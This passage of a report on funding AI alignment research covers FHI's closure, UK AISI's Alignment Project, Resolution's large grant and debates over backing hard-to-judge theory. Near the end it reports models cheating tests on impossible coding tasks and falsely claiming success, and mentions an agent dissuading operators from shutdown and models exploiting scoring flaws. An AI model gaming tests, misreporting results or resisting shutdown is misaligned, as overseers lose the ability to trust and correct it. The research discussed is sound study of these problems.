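Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI, described its final years in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) as a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy. He warned that his history was neither complete nor unbiased, but in it he also assigned some of the blame to FHI. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* (2024), he thought FHI might have needed to invest more in university politics and in its relationship with the faculty.

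FHI's closure suggests that universities do not always protect research that is hard to evaluate. A professor with a permanent post can work on an unusual question for decades, but most of FHI's staff had contracts that the faculty could decline to renew. They therefore depended on one host, much as MIRI's team depended on two leaders. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at FHI, had already become independent and continued after FHI closed.

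### Comparing the explanations

| Program | What happened | Stated reason | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Closed in April 2024 | The faculty blocked hiring and fundraising, then did not renew contracts | The freeze began two years before FTX collapsed |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Left MIRI in June 2024 | Leaders doubted it would produce results soon enough | MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million |
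| Refine | Ended in 2022 after one cohort | Its director saw better uses for his time | The LTFF had funded it |
| Learning-theoretic prize | Made no award in 2023 | The only entry was not good enough | The $50,000 went unspent |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Fell from 18 fellows to 12 in 2024 and cut its closing retreat | Money was short | Its co-founder had wanted more experiments since 2023 |
| LTFF grants | Put about 40 percent of fundable grants on hold in 2023 | Money was short | Its reserves covered about one month |

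Lack of money explains the last two cases, though PIBBSS was also changing direction for scientific reasons. It does not explain the first four. FHI was not allowed to raise money, MIRI had money but chose not to spend it on theory, and ALTER could not find a winner for the prize it offered. The Refine case is less certain. Its director did not name money as an obstacle, but he might have tried again if funding had been plentiful.

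Changed beliefs about how much time was left best explain MIRI's decision and played some part in Refine's. The appeal of experiments mainly explains why surviving groups changed their work. The host's withdrawal almost completely explains FHI's closure but doesn't explain the other cases.

The funding shortage probably did more damage after the closures than before them. Researchers from FHI and MIRI began to need new funding within about ten weeks of each other, in a year when SFF and the LTFF gave half as much to AI safety as the year before. With more small grants available, some of them could have continued the same work elsewhere. Abram Demski, for one, lost research time looking for money.

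## Open calls and large organizations for alignment theory

Far more money became available for alignment theory from 2025, but little of it came as the small personal grants that Demski and other independent theorists had lived on. A British government institute invited specialists to work on questions it had written. A year later, Coefficient Giving put $160 million into one new organization. Either way, the funder avoids judging many unfamiliar research agendas one at a time.

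### Stating the questions first

A fund manager reading an independent theorist's application has to judge both whether the question matters for alignment and whether the applicant can answer it. In an open call, the funder decides which questions matter and publishes a list before anyone applies. Reviewers then mostly judge how well a proposal would answer a question on the list, and specialists in established fields routinely make that kind of judgment.

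One critic of MIRI's 2017 grant had recommended a call of this kind, and another forum member had doubted that anyone could state the questions precisely enough. Eight years later, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried it. UK AISI grouped its questions by academic discipline, in rough order from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. *Learning Theory*, for example, turns the worry that a model may behave well in training and badly afterward into a question about generalization, or how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Mathematicians who study machine learning have worked on generalization for decades, so they can start on the problem without reading years of forum posts about AI risk.

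The applicants are also easier to judge. AISI asked each team for links to its five most relevant earlier works. An established professor's earlier works give reviewers the kind of evidence that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had about its biologists and that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) often lacked about its grantees.

AISI's researchers still had to make the hard judgment about which questions matter, but they made it only once, when they wrote the list. If they picked unhelpful questions, even excellent answers would not make AI much safer. They acknowledged that the list reflected their own interests. Many questions were about debate and other forms of scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) because AISI's team and its collaborators had worked on those.

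### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched its call, the Alignment Project, on July 30, 2025. Applicants had six weeks to submit up to 500 words on their problem, 500 on their deliverables and timetable, and 200 on their budget. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At full length, these would have totaled close to a million words, and the published timetable allowed one week for the first screening.

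AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the revised proposals. Sixty projects won funding, at most 7.5 percent of all proposals. They shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, or about $600,000. This is around 14 times the LTFF's average grant, though many of the AISI grants fund a whole team.

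The reviewers scored proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely use, and whether the team could deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for a well-defined problem, a clear method, expected outcomes and "clear, tangible outputs." A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe under certain conditions can provide all of these, but someone who wants to spend a year working out what it means for an AI system to have a goal would struggle to give a timetable for the work.

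The payment rules favored universities too. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after a team had reported on its milestones, so someone else had to cover salaries until then. The guidance also required applicants to belong to a university, a registered nonprofit or a company, so an independent theorist would have needed to find a host organization first.

The grants did not last much longer than the LTFF's. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives a default length of one year and a range of 6 to 24 months. But a professor whose grant ends still has a job and can keep thinking about the problem while applying for more money.

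Some of the advisers specifically wanted proofs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argued on the AI Security Institute's site that provable guarantees are the right aim when a solution has to withstand optimization pressure. Training may well produce a model that exploits a flaw in its scoring, even one that a tester trying ordinary cases would never find.

### What the grantees study

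Public descriptions of 11 projects give some idea of what AISI funded. UK AISI describes three, chosen to show the portfolio's range, and Brooks describes the four in Canada. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E), adds two. The Toulouse School of Economics announced another in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced the last.

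| Researchers | Subject | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Economic theory |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Interactions between people and AI systems that may be misaligned | Economic theory |
| Zhijing Jin | Safety guarantees when several AI agents work together | Game theory |
| Benjamin Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Mathematical model |
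| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy | What data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Probably statistical theory |
| Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training can serve as a trustworthy safeguard | Statistical theory |
| Bei Jiang | The chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch | Statistics applied to language models |
| Yonatan Kahn | How models learn from simulated physics data with known answers | Theory and experiments |
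| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | Theory and experiments |
| LawZero | An AI system that judges evidence and has as little agency as possible | System design and experiments |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Experiments |

Six of the 11 projects are mainly theoretical, four combine theory or statistics with building and testing, one is experimental, and none is philosophy. These proportions may not hold for the rest of the 60, because the sample is small and AISI and the universities chose which projects to publicize. The Alignment Project also helped fund *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an experimental paper on an extra stage of training meant to improve a model's behavior.

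Several of the projects apply a well-developed theory to a new case. Bergemann and Morris, for example, work on mechanism design, the study of what rules would lead self-interested people to act as the designer wants. They plan to study how those rules would change for AI systems, because a developer, unlike an employer, can make an agent remember or forget what it has done.

Jiang's project addresses an alignment problem that is especially well suited to an existing field, statistics. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Statisticians have standard tools for estimating the probability of very rare events, such as extreme floods, but researchers have seldom used them on language models.

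### The missing second round

In February 2026, UK AISI said it would open a second round that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programs.

AISI's notice gives no reason. But in the same year its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of the alignment team left to found Resolution. They had written the questions and advised applicants. An open call depends less than a stipend fund on its staff's opinion of each applicant, but it may still be hard to repeat once those staff leave.

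Most of the 60 projects have a year or two to produce results, and some will need more money before a new funding round opens. The Canadian teams have better prospects than most, because their $165,000 grants can be extended for a second year.

### Other calls, and Safeguarded AI

Open Philanthropy had run open calls before, though mostly for experiments. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $14.5 million in grants from one of them. That call's restriction to work with deep learning systems ruled out most of agent foundations.

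Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals was larger and broader, offering about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of these still called for experiments on language models, but a few allowed theoretical work, including the study of which solution a neural network tends to learn when several fit its training data equally well, and work that clarifies the risks from powerful AI. That year, Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1,557,000 for operating expenses and funded research on AI safety and computational complexity at the University of Texas at Austin.

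Britain's largest program of this kind predates the Alignment Project. Transformer reports that the research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI in 2024, more than twice what the Alignment Project has raised. ARIA chose one approach to safety and paid specialists to work on parts of it. In the original design, researchers would build a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings and write an exact specification of acceptable outcomes. Before acting, the AI system would have to prove that its plan met the specification in that model.

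For a power grid, the specification might limit the chance of a blackout. Engineers have good models of power grids and know what a blackout is. Nobody has a comparable model of human society or an agreed specification of harm, so the approach suits narrow uses better than general-purpose AI systems. ARIA can judge whether a team has built a working proof checker long before anyone knows whether such a model and specification are possible.

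### Resolution

Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, aims to do theory on a scale that no alignment organization has tried. Irving founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also from AISI, and with Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors had backed in 2023. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

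Resolution's founders think that AI companies mostly test their models for problems and fix what they find. This can work well for a time, but it does not show when the fixes will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behavior during training and testing will continue in situations people cannot control.

A better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn would supply some of these reasons. Others could come from asymptotic guarantees, theorems that might show that, under certain assumptions, the chance of unsafe behavior falls below an acceptable level with enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove any for them. It hopes to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, and then to bring real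 training as close to those assumptions as it can.

Debate, Irving's 2018 proposal, shows why this takes several kinds of theory. A theorem might show that honesty by both AI debaters is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. But the result is useless if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium, and predicting whether it will requires a theory of learning. Resolution wants the people working on these two problems to talk constantly. Separate organizations that compare notes every six months would do so only about six times if superintelligence arrives in three years.

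### Proofs as a filter for automated research

Resolution also plans to have AI systems do much of the research. Its founders point to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and to new mathematics produced by AI, such as the disproof of Paul Erdős's well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems can generate ideas much faster than people can check them, so the main difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress.

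The founders argue that theory helps because it adds another test. In their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments." Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are sound. If an experiment approves 90 percent of the sound ideas and 20 percent of the unsound ones, 235 ideas pass, and only 45 of them (19 percent) are sound. Suppose researchers then look for proofs, and find convincing ones for 80 percent of the sound ideas that are left and 10 percent of the unsound ones. The share of sound ideas among those that pass both tests is:

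36 ÷ (36 + 19) ≈ 65 percent

The improvement depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. For example, if the experiment and the proof use the same poor definition of honesty, an unsound idea that passes one will probably pass the other. Resolution accepts that its proofs will be about simplified models, and that even a formal proof will leave some doubt that an experiment could reduce. The founders are also not confident that automation will work in time, and cite the warning by Bowkis and colleagues about mistakes that are hard to catch.

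For now, much of the work is ordinary engineering, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the output of another's. People still choose which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, because the founders think the best human researchers have much better judgment about this than current models do.

### What $160 million pays for

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and more than the LTFF gave away in total. Of that, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. A funder can check both without understanding the research, but neither shows whether the research is good.

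The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The same funder had organized a far longer review before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had more evidence to judge by in 2026, because Irving had helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, which every major AI company now uses, and had just helped run an international research fund.

Coefficient Giving now also moves fast as a matter of policy. It says a shortage of staff time is the main thing holding back its AI safety work, and that it wants to bet big from the start when it strongly believes in a team. A grant of $160 million does not take a thousand times as much staff time as one of $160,000, so a funder short of staff time has a strong reason to prefer organizations to individuals. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. Two other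 large grants went to groups that mostly do empirical work. Redwood Research, which designs ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned, received more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also began looking for people to start new organizations. This could suit a theorist who wants to manage a team, but probably not one who wants to work on a problem alone.

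### One organization, several directors

A large organization can easily end up with a single view of which research is worth doing. To avoid this, Resolution plans a federated structure in which a handful of research directors each choose the direction, culture and staff of their own area. The areas under consideration include scalable oversight, learning theory, the Alignment Research Center's approach to explaining neural networks, and game theory (including agent foundations). The final list depends on which directors Resolution can recruit.

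Under this arrangement, someone who understands a subject can decide what to fund within it. Otherwise, a committee at Coefficient Giving would have to compare, say, a theorem about debate with one about the geometry of neural networks. But every director reports to Irving, and at first all the money comes from Coefficient Giving. MIRI's agent foundations team had more varied donors and still had to leave when two leaders lost confidence in its work.

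Resolution hopes to raise money from other funders once it can show success with partly automated theory and experiments. Its original target was $100 million to $150 million, and it is preparing to seek at least ten times as much if the approach works. A division whose ideas take ten years to mature would do little to help it raise that money.

Resolution's founders expect to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking that results would not help someone build a dangerous system. This should make Resolution easier for outsiders to judge than MIRI was after 2018. They also chose not to join an AI company, partly because if they find that alignment is harder than people think, it would be easier to say so loudly from outside.

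### Outside Resolution

The base grant includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared services the field depends on. Resolution's researchers could understand technical proposals that most grantmakers cannot. But they would often be judging colleagues or competitors, as MIRI's researchers were when they advised the LTFF.

Resolution admits that it may make it harder for others to enter the field. It plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently intend to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. It also pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it does not match what employees of the leading AI companies can earn in shares. Experienced people who join it may have less time for newcomers. The first PIBBSS fellowship needed 14 mentors for 20 fellows. If Resolution hired 10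 people who each mentored one or two newcomers a year, and they all stopped, 10 to 20 mentoring places a year would disappear.

The founders call this effect unwelcome and have asked for ideas on how the field could create openings, such as postdoctoral positions for young researchers with their own agendas. They are also talking to organizations that focus on training.

Resolution regards the Alignment Research Center and Simplex as sister organizations and says they are growing as well. Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute by 2025. The Alignment Research Center was advertising research jobs in 2026 and offering more than $150,000 in prizes. Both organizations can show funders some experimental results before their theories are complete.

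### Work that is still looking for definitions

Most of this new money pays for mathematics that starts from stated assumptions. For example, a game theorist assumes that AI agents have certain goals and information, then proves what they will do. Other game theorists can check the proof and argue about the assumptions. Conceptual research often begins before anyone knows which assumptions to make or what the central terms should mean.

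Resolution's founders recognize how hard that stage is, writing that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions." They list agent foundations among their interests, but expect some of its deep ideas to prove useful in more ordinary ways, combined with current language models. That approach would do more for theorists whose ideas are ready to apply than for those who think current models are the wrong place to look.

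Some of the money goes to work on definitions. Van Roy's Alignment Project grant is for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Evan Hubinger and colleagues addressed much the same question in 2019, mainly in words. Van Roy's project is far easier to fund than an open-ended inquiry into misalignment because he is a Stanford professor and has a specific thing to deliver. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also supports the Alignment Project, has issued its own call for research on when "goal" is the right concept for predicting an AI system's behavior. This is an old question in agent foundations, but framing it in terms of prediction means that answers can be tested against what systems do.

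The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit, goes further and treats definitions as one of its main products. Its founders include cryptographers, whose field has a good record of making vague ideas exact. For most of history, people called a code secure if nobody had broken it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser, now an adviser to the Alignment Project, and Silvio Micali proposed a precise definition. Roughly, an encrypted message is secure if seeing it does not help anyone with realistic computing power learn anything about its contents. Cryptographers could then prove that a method met the definition, given an assumption about which problems are hard for computers. They could also improve the definition when they discovered attacks it had overlooked.

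RESI expects definitions and working methods to develop together in AI safety too, with impossibility proofs showing when researchers need to restate a problem. Cryptographers had an advantage, though, because people were already attacking real codes. Alignment researchers have to write definitions for systems that don't exist yet, so a bad definition may go unnoticed for longer.

Researchers who have neither a professorship nor a place in one of these organizations have gained the least. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the five recipients in or near agent foundations together received less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving granted Resolution. A researcher with neither position could apply to Resolution, ask it for a regrant, or find a university willing to host a project. All three would be difficult for someone who cannot yet say what the project will deliver,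 and the LTFF has not been an option since the summer of 2026.

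## Arguments for and against funding work that cannot yet be judged

A researcher who cannot say what a project will deliver is asking a funder to take a good deal on trust. People who think funders should sometimes agree usually rely on three premises:

1. Measurable work misses some of the central problems of alignment.
2. A few people can recognize who is likely to make progress on those problems, even if most reviewers can't.
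3. Paying for the attempt costs little compared with what is at stake.

Critics answer that theorists who cannot test their ideas don't know what to work on next, and that their results will come too late. They also argue that without a reliable test, funders give money to whoever is most persuasive.

### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argued that most alignment researchers pick easy problems rather than ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

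He explained how this could happen with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the ELK problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and has some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Nobody has to prefer easy problems for the field to drift toward them. Suppose 100 researchers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 60 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second have enough to show to carry on. After three years, the numbers left are:

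Hard problems: 100 × 0.6³ ≈ 22

Easy problems: 100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73

The share working on hard problems has fallen from half to 23 percent. Wentworth acknowledged that this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones to study.

He also thought newcomers avoid the hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds returns to something easier. Afterward she justifies this, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest.

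Wentworth took it as given that most of the field behaves like Bob and Carol, and linked to earlier essays rather than trying to prove it. Some readers agreed. One, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years, commented under *The Field of AI Alignment* that the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. A later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth criticized was a sensible preference for problems that people can solve.

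An online critic of Open Philanthropy made a related complaint, that it was counting on AI systems to finish alignment research while mainly funding techniques that would not work on superintelligent systems. The critic thought it favored these techniques because academics could make progress on them and grantmakers could easily assess that progress. According to the critic, promising people took jobs they considered pointless because those were the jobs available, and two whom the critic had recently met had more or less burned out. Other donors might also assume that such a large funder had technical research covered. Another commenter, following the same line of argument, described a feedback loop in which quick, easy-to-assess work makes a subject look productive, which attracts more money and people to it.

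Kidd's case for funding PIBBSS was more cautious. AI companies were already doing a lot of applied research, so it made sense for at least one organization to specialize in basic research as a hedge, since that research could be critical if alignment proved harder than Kidd expected.

### Does measurable work miss something central?

Bowkis and colleagues give a good reason to think so. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. If each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in a way that would undermine them all, the chance is at least 10 percent. An eleventh experiment that relies on the same theory would barely help, so someone has to think about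 whether the theory is right.

This shows that some important questions need conceptual work, but not that any particular agenda answers them. Theorists do not agree on what the hard problems are. One commenter pointed out that the lists of hard problems Wentworth linked to all differ, and that Paul Christiano had written a 27-point list of disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. If most of these lists are wrong, researchers who refuse to be distracted by easier problems could spend years on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had done as much harm as streetlighting, which means working on problems because they are easier.

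The history of AI is also a reason for caution. In the comments, the researcher Leo Gao compared Wentworth's view to that of older language researchers who insisted that neural networks had missed the essence of language. Those networks turned out to be major progress. Many academics dismissed GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how performance improves with scale. At the time, nobody could be sure whether such work was a step toward general intelligence or a dead end.

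Wentworth replied that a funder can ask whether a result will still be useful once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and many other things have changed. He was fairly positive about interpretability by this test. He said that if researchers had about ten times as much time as seemed likely, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. So even in his view, some of the work that matters involves experiments.

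### Can a few people recognize promising work?

Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He wrote that such people tend to see ways to approach the hard problems immediately, because they know many mathematical tools and can borrow one from a similar problem. He named the attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example. He did not think only theorists could make progress, and he has no doctorate himself.

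A funder could test this advice fairly easily. One commenter asked whether anyone had checked if physicists make progress on the core problems or just spend longer facing them. Another thought creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more than the kind of intelligence physics selects for. A third replied that they had seen no promising work from people with those qualities who were not also visibly very smart.

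Even Wentworth's chosen group did not share his judgment. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD, thought that blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly and that work on debate was vitally important. In a parody of Wentworth's post, Gietelink Oldenziel accused him of dismissing work without following it closely.

Individual judges have a better record than this dispute suggests, but the evidence is limited. Hubinger and the other regrantors backed Timaeus early, and Turner repeatedly found more than Habryka had expected. These cases show that some people can spot productive researchers. But outsiders could tell that the judges had chosen well because the research in both cases later produced experimental results. A judge equally good at choosing pure theorists would have no comparable way to demonstrate it.

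### Is the cost small?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team, suggested in the comments that someone with $30,000 a year could start thinking about alignment from scratch, and likened each person who did so to a lottery ticket. At that rate, supporting 100 people for two years would cost $6 million, less than 4 percent of Resolution's grant.

The return is much harder to estimate. One of Kidd's critics argued that if AI advances gradually, developers' simpler methods will probably be good enough, and if it advances suddenly, nobody will have time to use anything else. On this view, theory helps only in a fairly narrow set of cases. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the simpler methods fail, a 30 percent chance that there would then be time to use an alternative, and a 2 percent chance that a $10 million program finds one that developers adopt:

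0.3 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0018

A 1-in-560 chance of preventing a catastrophe would be a bargain at $10 million, but that estimate depends on the 2 percent figure, for which nobody has good evidence. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the chance is about 1 in 560,000. The stakes are also the same for every alignment project, so they can justify spending more on alignment in general but not funding theory ahead of experiments.

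Work that cannot yet be judged also takes up people's time, and some burn out. One commenter, isolated and unfunded, had several times spent months on the hard version of the problem and burned out each time. A junior researcher described burning out from the pressure to keep producing papers. Another had stopped trying to keep up that output and was much happier, but said the need to show progress on short-term grants had delayed the decision. Longer stipends would help with the pressure to publish, but people working alone on the hard version may also need colleagues.

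### Theory without feedback

Ammann's worry about theories that never lead to anything concrete can be put in numbers. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 35 percent chance. An experiment after the third step could catch an error before anyone builds on it. One of Wentworth's commenters quoted Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

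*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applies this to the Alignment Research Center's search for explanations of neural networks. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. Another of Wentworth's commenters went further and called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds." The commenter thought the alignment community's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Meanwhile, theorists had assumed agents with unlimited computing power, or with a sharp boundary between the agent and the world.

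Someone replied that machine learning theorists routinely make both assumptions. For example, the standard theorem that neural networks can approximate almost any function puts no limit on the size of the network. Agent foundations researchers, by contrast, tried to do without the boundary. This is a fair defense of the assumptions, but it does not answer Ammann's question of how theorists know which result to pursue next.

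The exchange about Darwin, Carnot and Shannon comes closer to an answer. The commenter who brought them up argued that most work that founds a new field does get feedback from reality, but often in a form that other scientists of the time would not recognize. Teixeira broadly agreed, but rejected the view that, because superintelligence does not exist yet, alignment researchers need long periods of philosophy before they look at any real system.

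Historical examples support both sides. Darwin studied specimens and bred pigeons, Carnot wrote about steam engines more than a century after people began using them, and Shannon worked for a telephone company, so all three had real systems to think about. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has argued more generally that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, with the telescope and the airplane among his examples. But Darwin, Carnot and Shannon didn't work to anything like a six-month deadline. Darwin, for example, published his theory about 20 years after he first thought of it.

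Darwin and Einstein also got feedback from people. One commenter reported that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500. Some of these letters were personal, but even theorists with a reputation for solitude had colleagues to argue with. A funder who cannot ask for measurements can still ask who regularly criticizes the work and what would make the researcher abandon it.

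The harder disagreement is over whether today's language models are early versions of the systems alignment theory is about, as steam engines were for Carnot's theory. If they are, theorists who ignore them are ignoring relevant evidence. If superintelligent systems will work very differently, quick experiments on current models could lead researchers to ask the wrong questions.

### Results that come too late

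MIRI closed its team partly because its leaders did not expect results soon enough. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that even a successful theory needs time to spread. If powerful AI is five years away or less, developers are unlikely to replace their whole way of building systems, so research that fits current methods is much more likely to be used.

The usual reply is that theory doesn't have to be finished, because AI systems may do much of the remaining work. Open Philanthropy's critic argued that people can't safely ask an AI system to solve alignment until they understand the question much better. A better definition of the problem might therefore be useful even if no human ever proves a theorem from it. Resolution hopes to use theory similarly, to filter what AI researchers produce.

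This is a good reply to the complaint about time, but it means a funder should look for theory that is clear enough for other people, and their AI systems, to use within a few years. An agenda that only its author understands would not help much.

### Rewarding persuasive people

Wentworth had given his own version of the third objection in the earlier argument about government funding. He argued that bad research does harm even when good research is also funded, because newcomers and outside funders can no longer find the good work. He illustrated this with a folk tale in which a leprechaun shows a farmer which tree his gold is buried under. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree, makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it, and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon.

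Offering more money for illegible research could attract imitators who are hard to tell from serious researchers. The commenter who had burned out wanted more support for people attempting hard problems, but warned that grifters could easily exploit simple changes to funding. Another commenter cited the economist Robin Hanson's point that people gain by advocating what will turn out to be correct when they soon learn whether a decision was right, but gain by advocating what is already popular when they learn late or never.

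This problem also affects legible research, where researchers can get good results on a test that has little to do with safety. Wentworth imagined the head of an AI company consulting two safety experts, one of whom thinks alignment is incompatible with racing to build advanced AI. The company adopts a version of the other expert's view. Measurable results would not prevent this, because the company is choosing which results matter.

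### Betting on the judges

If only a few people can judge the work, a funder might look for ways to apply their judgment to more research than they can review themselves. Yudkowsky has often complained that the field can identify research he would consider good only by having him look at it, which he cannot do for every proposal. One commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* proposed forecasting how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years. When someone asked who "MIRI" now meant, since most of its older researchers had left, another commenter suggested naming Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth as the judges.

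In that version, a funder opens a betting market on each proposal and funds those with the highest prices. Afterward, the judges read a random sample of the proposals. Bets on the sampled proposals pay out according to the judges' verdicts, and all other bets are refunded.

Suppose judges read 10 of 100 proposals. A ticket on a proposal pays $1 if the judges approve it and is refunded if they don't read it. A trader who thinks a proposal would have a 60 percent chance of approval buys a ticket for 40 cents, expecting to gain 20 cents if the judges read it. Since the chance of that is one in ten, the expected gain is 2 cents, or 5 percent of the money tied up. If the judges wait five years to see how the research turned out, that is about 1 percent a year. The commenter saw this problem and suggested letting traders bet several times what they deposit, since most bets would be refunded.

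More generous terms would not fix mistakes by the judges. Suppose 20 of the 100 proposals are valuable, and the judges would approve 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. They would approve 12 valuable proposals and 16 others, so the share of approved proposals that are valuable is:

12 ÷ (12 + 16) ≈ 43 percent

Traders who predict the judges perfectly will reproduce this list, mistakes included. If the judges do no better than chance, 20 percent of the proposals on it will be worthwhile, the same as in a lottery. If applicants learn over time what the judges like, and the judges start approving 40 percent of the worthless proposals, the worthwhile share drops to 27 percent. The commenter who suggested the market saw this incentive as an advantage, because few people write proposals to please these judges unless a funder asks for them.

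A skeptic doubted that a public market would add much information, and noted that the three judges spent little time assessing research. The skeptic preferred that grantmakers who know the field make the forecasts and practice on finished research, which gives an answer immediately instead of in five years. With older work, a funder could also compare the grantmakers' and judges' opinions with what other researchers later found useful.

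### When proofs are cheap to check

AI systems now prove hard theorems, and a computer can check any proof written in a formal language. This removes part of the funder's difficulty in judging research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy needed outside professors to find the errors in MIRI's proofs, but software can now do much of that work.

A person still has to notice what the definitions leave out. For example, if a theorem about shutdown defines resisting as disabling the off switch, an agent that talks its operators out of pressing the switch does not count as resisting.

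Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. These include deciding what an experiment implies about a future system and, as funders must, deciding which research directions deserve resources.

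AI systems could make these judgments harder. Developers train them partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those people miss. Their mistakes may also be unfamiliar. For instance, an AI system doing research might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py," revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one system share blind spots, produce far more work than people can read, and may eventually rely on arguments nobody can follow. Some problems are already visible. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of cases.

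Bowkis and colleagues expect that, at a late stage of automation, human researchers will act much like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. Every alignment researcher would then have the same difficulty judging work that funders of conceptual work have now, with many more proposals to read. AI systems may also concentrate on problems where progress is easy to see. One of Wentworth's commenters expected them to be much better at measurable safety work than at the core problems, because both the models and the people directing them are biased toward it.

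A grant for proving a stated theorem buys less than it used to, since an AI system may be able to prove it for the price of the computing time. Choosing definitions and spotting irrelevant results become the scarce skills, and funders find these the hardest to recognize. Cheap proofs could therefore strengthen the case for supporting a few theorists with good judgment, while making it easier for those without it to look productive.

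Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test that judgment. Researchers could give people or AI systems the notes and code from a finished project they have not seen, and check whether they continue it sensibly. Researchers could also ask non-experts, with various kinds of help, to judge work that experts can assess reliably. Or they could have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and score these by how well a second system can predict the original conclusions from them. A funder would have much less to read, but would still depend on the original conclusions being right.
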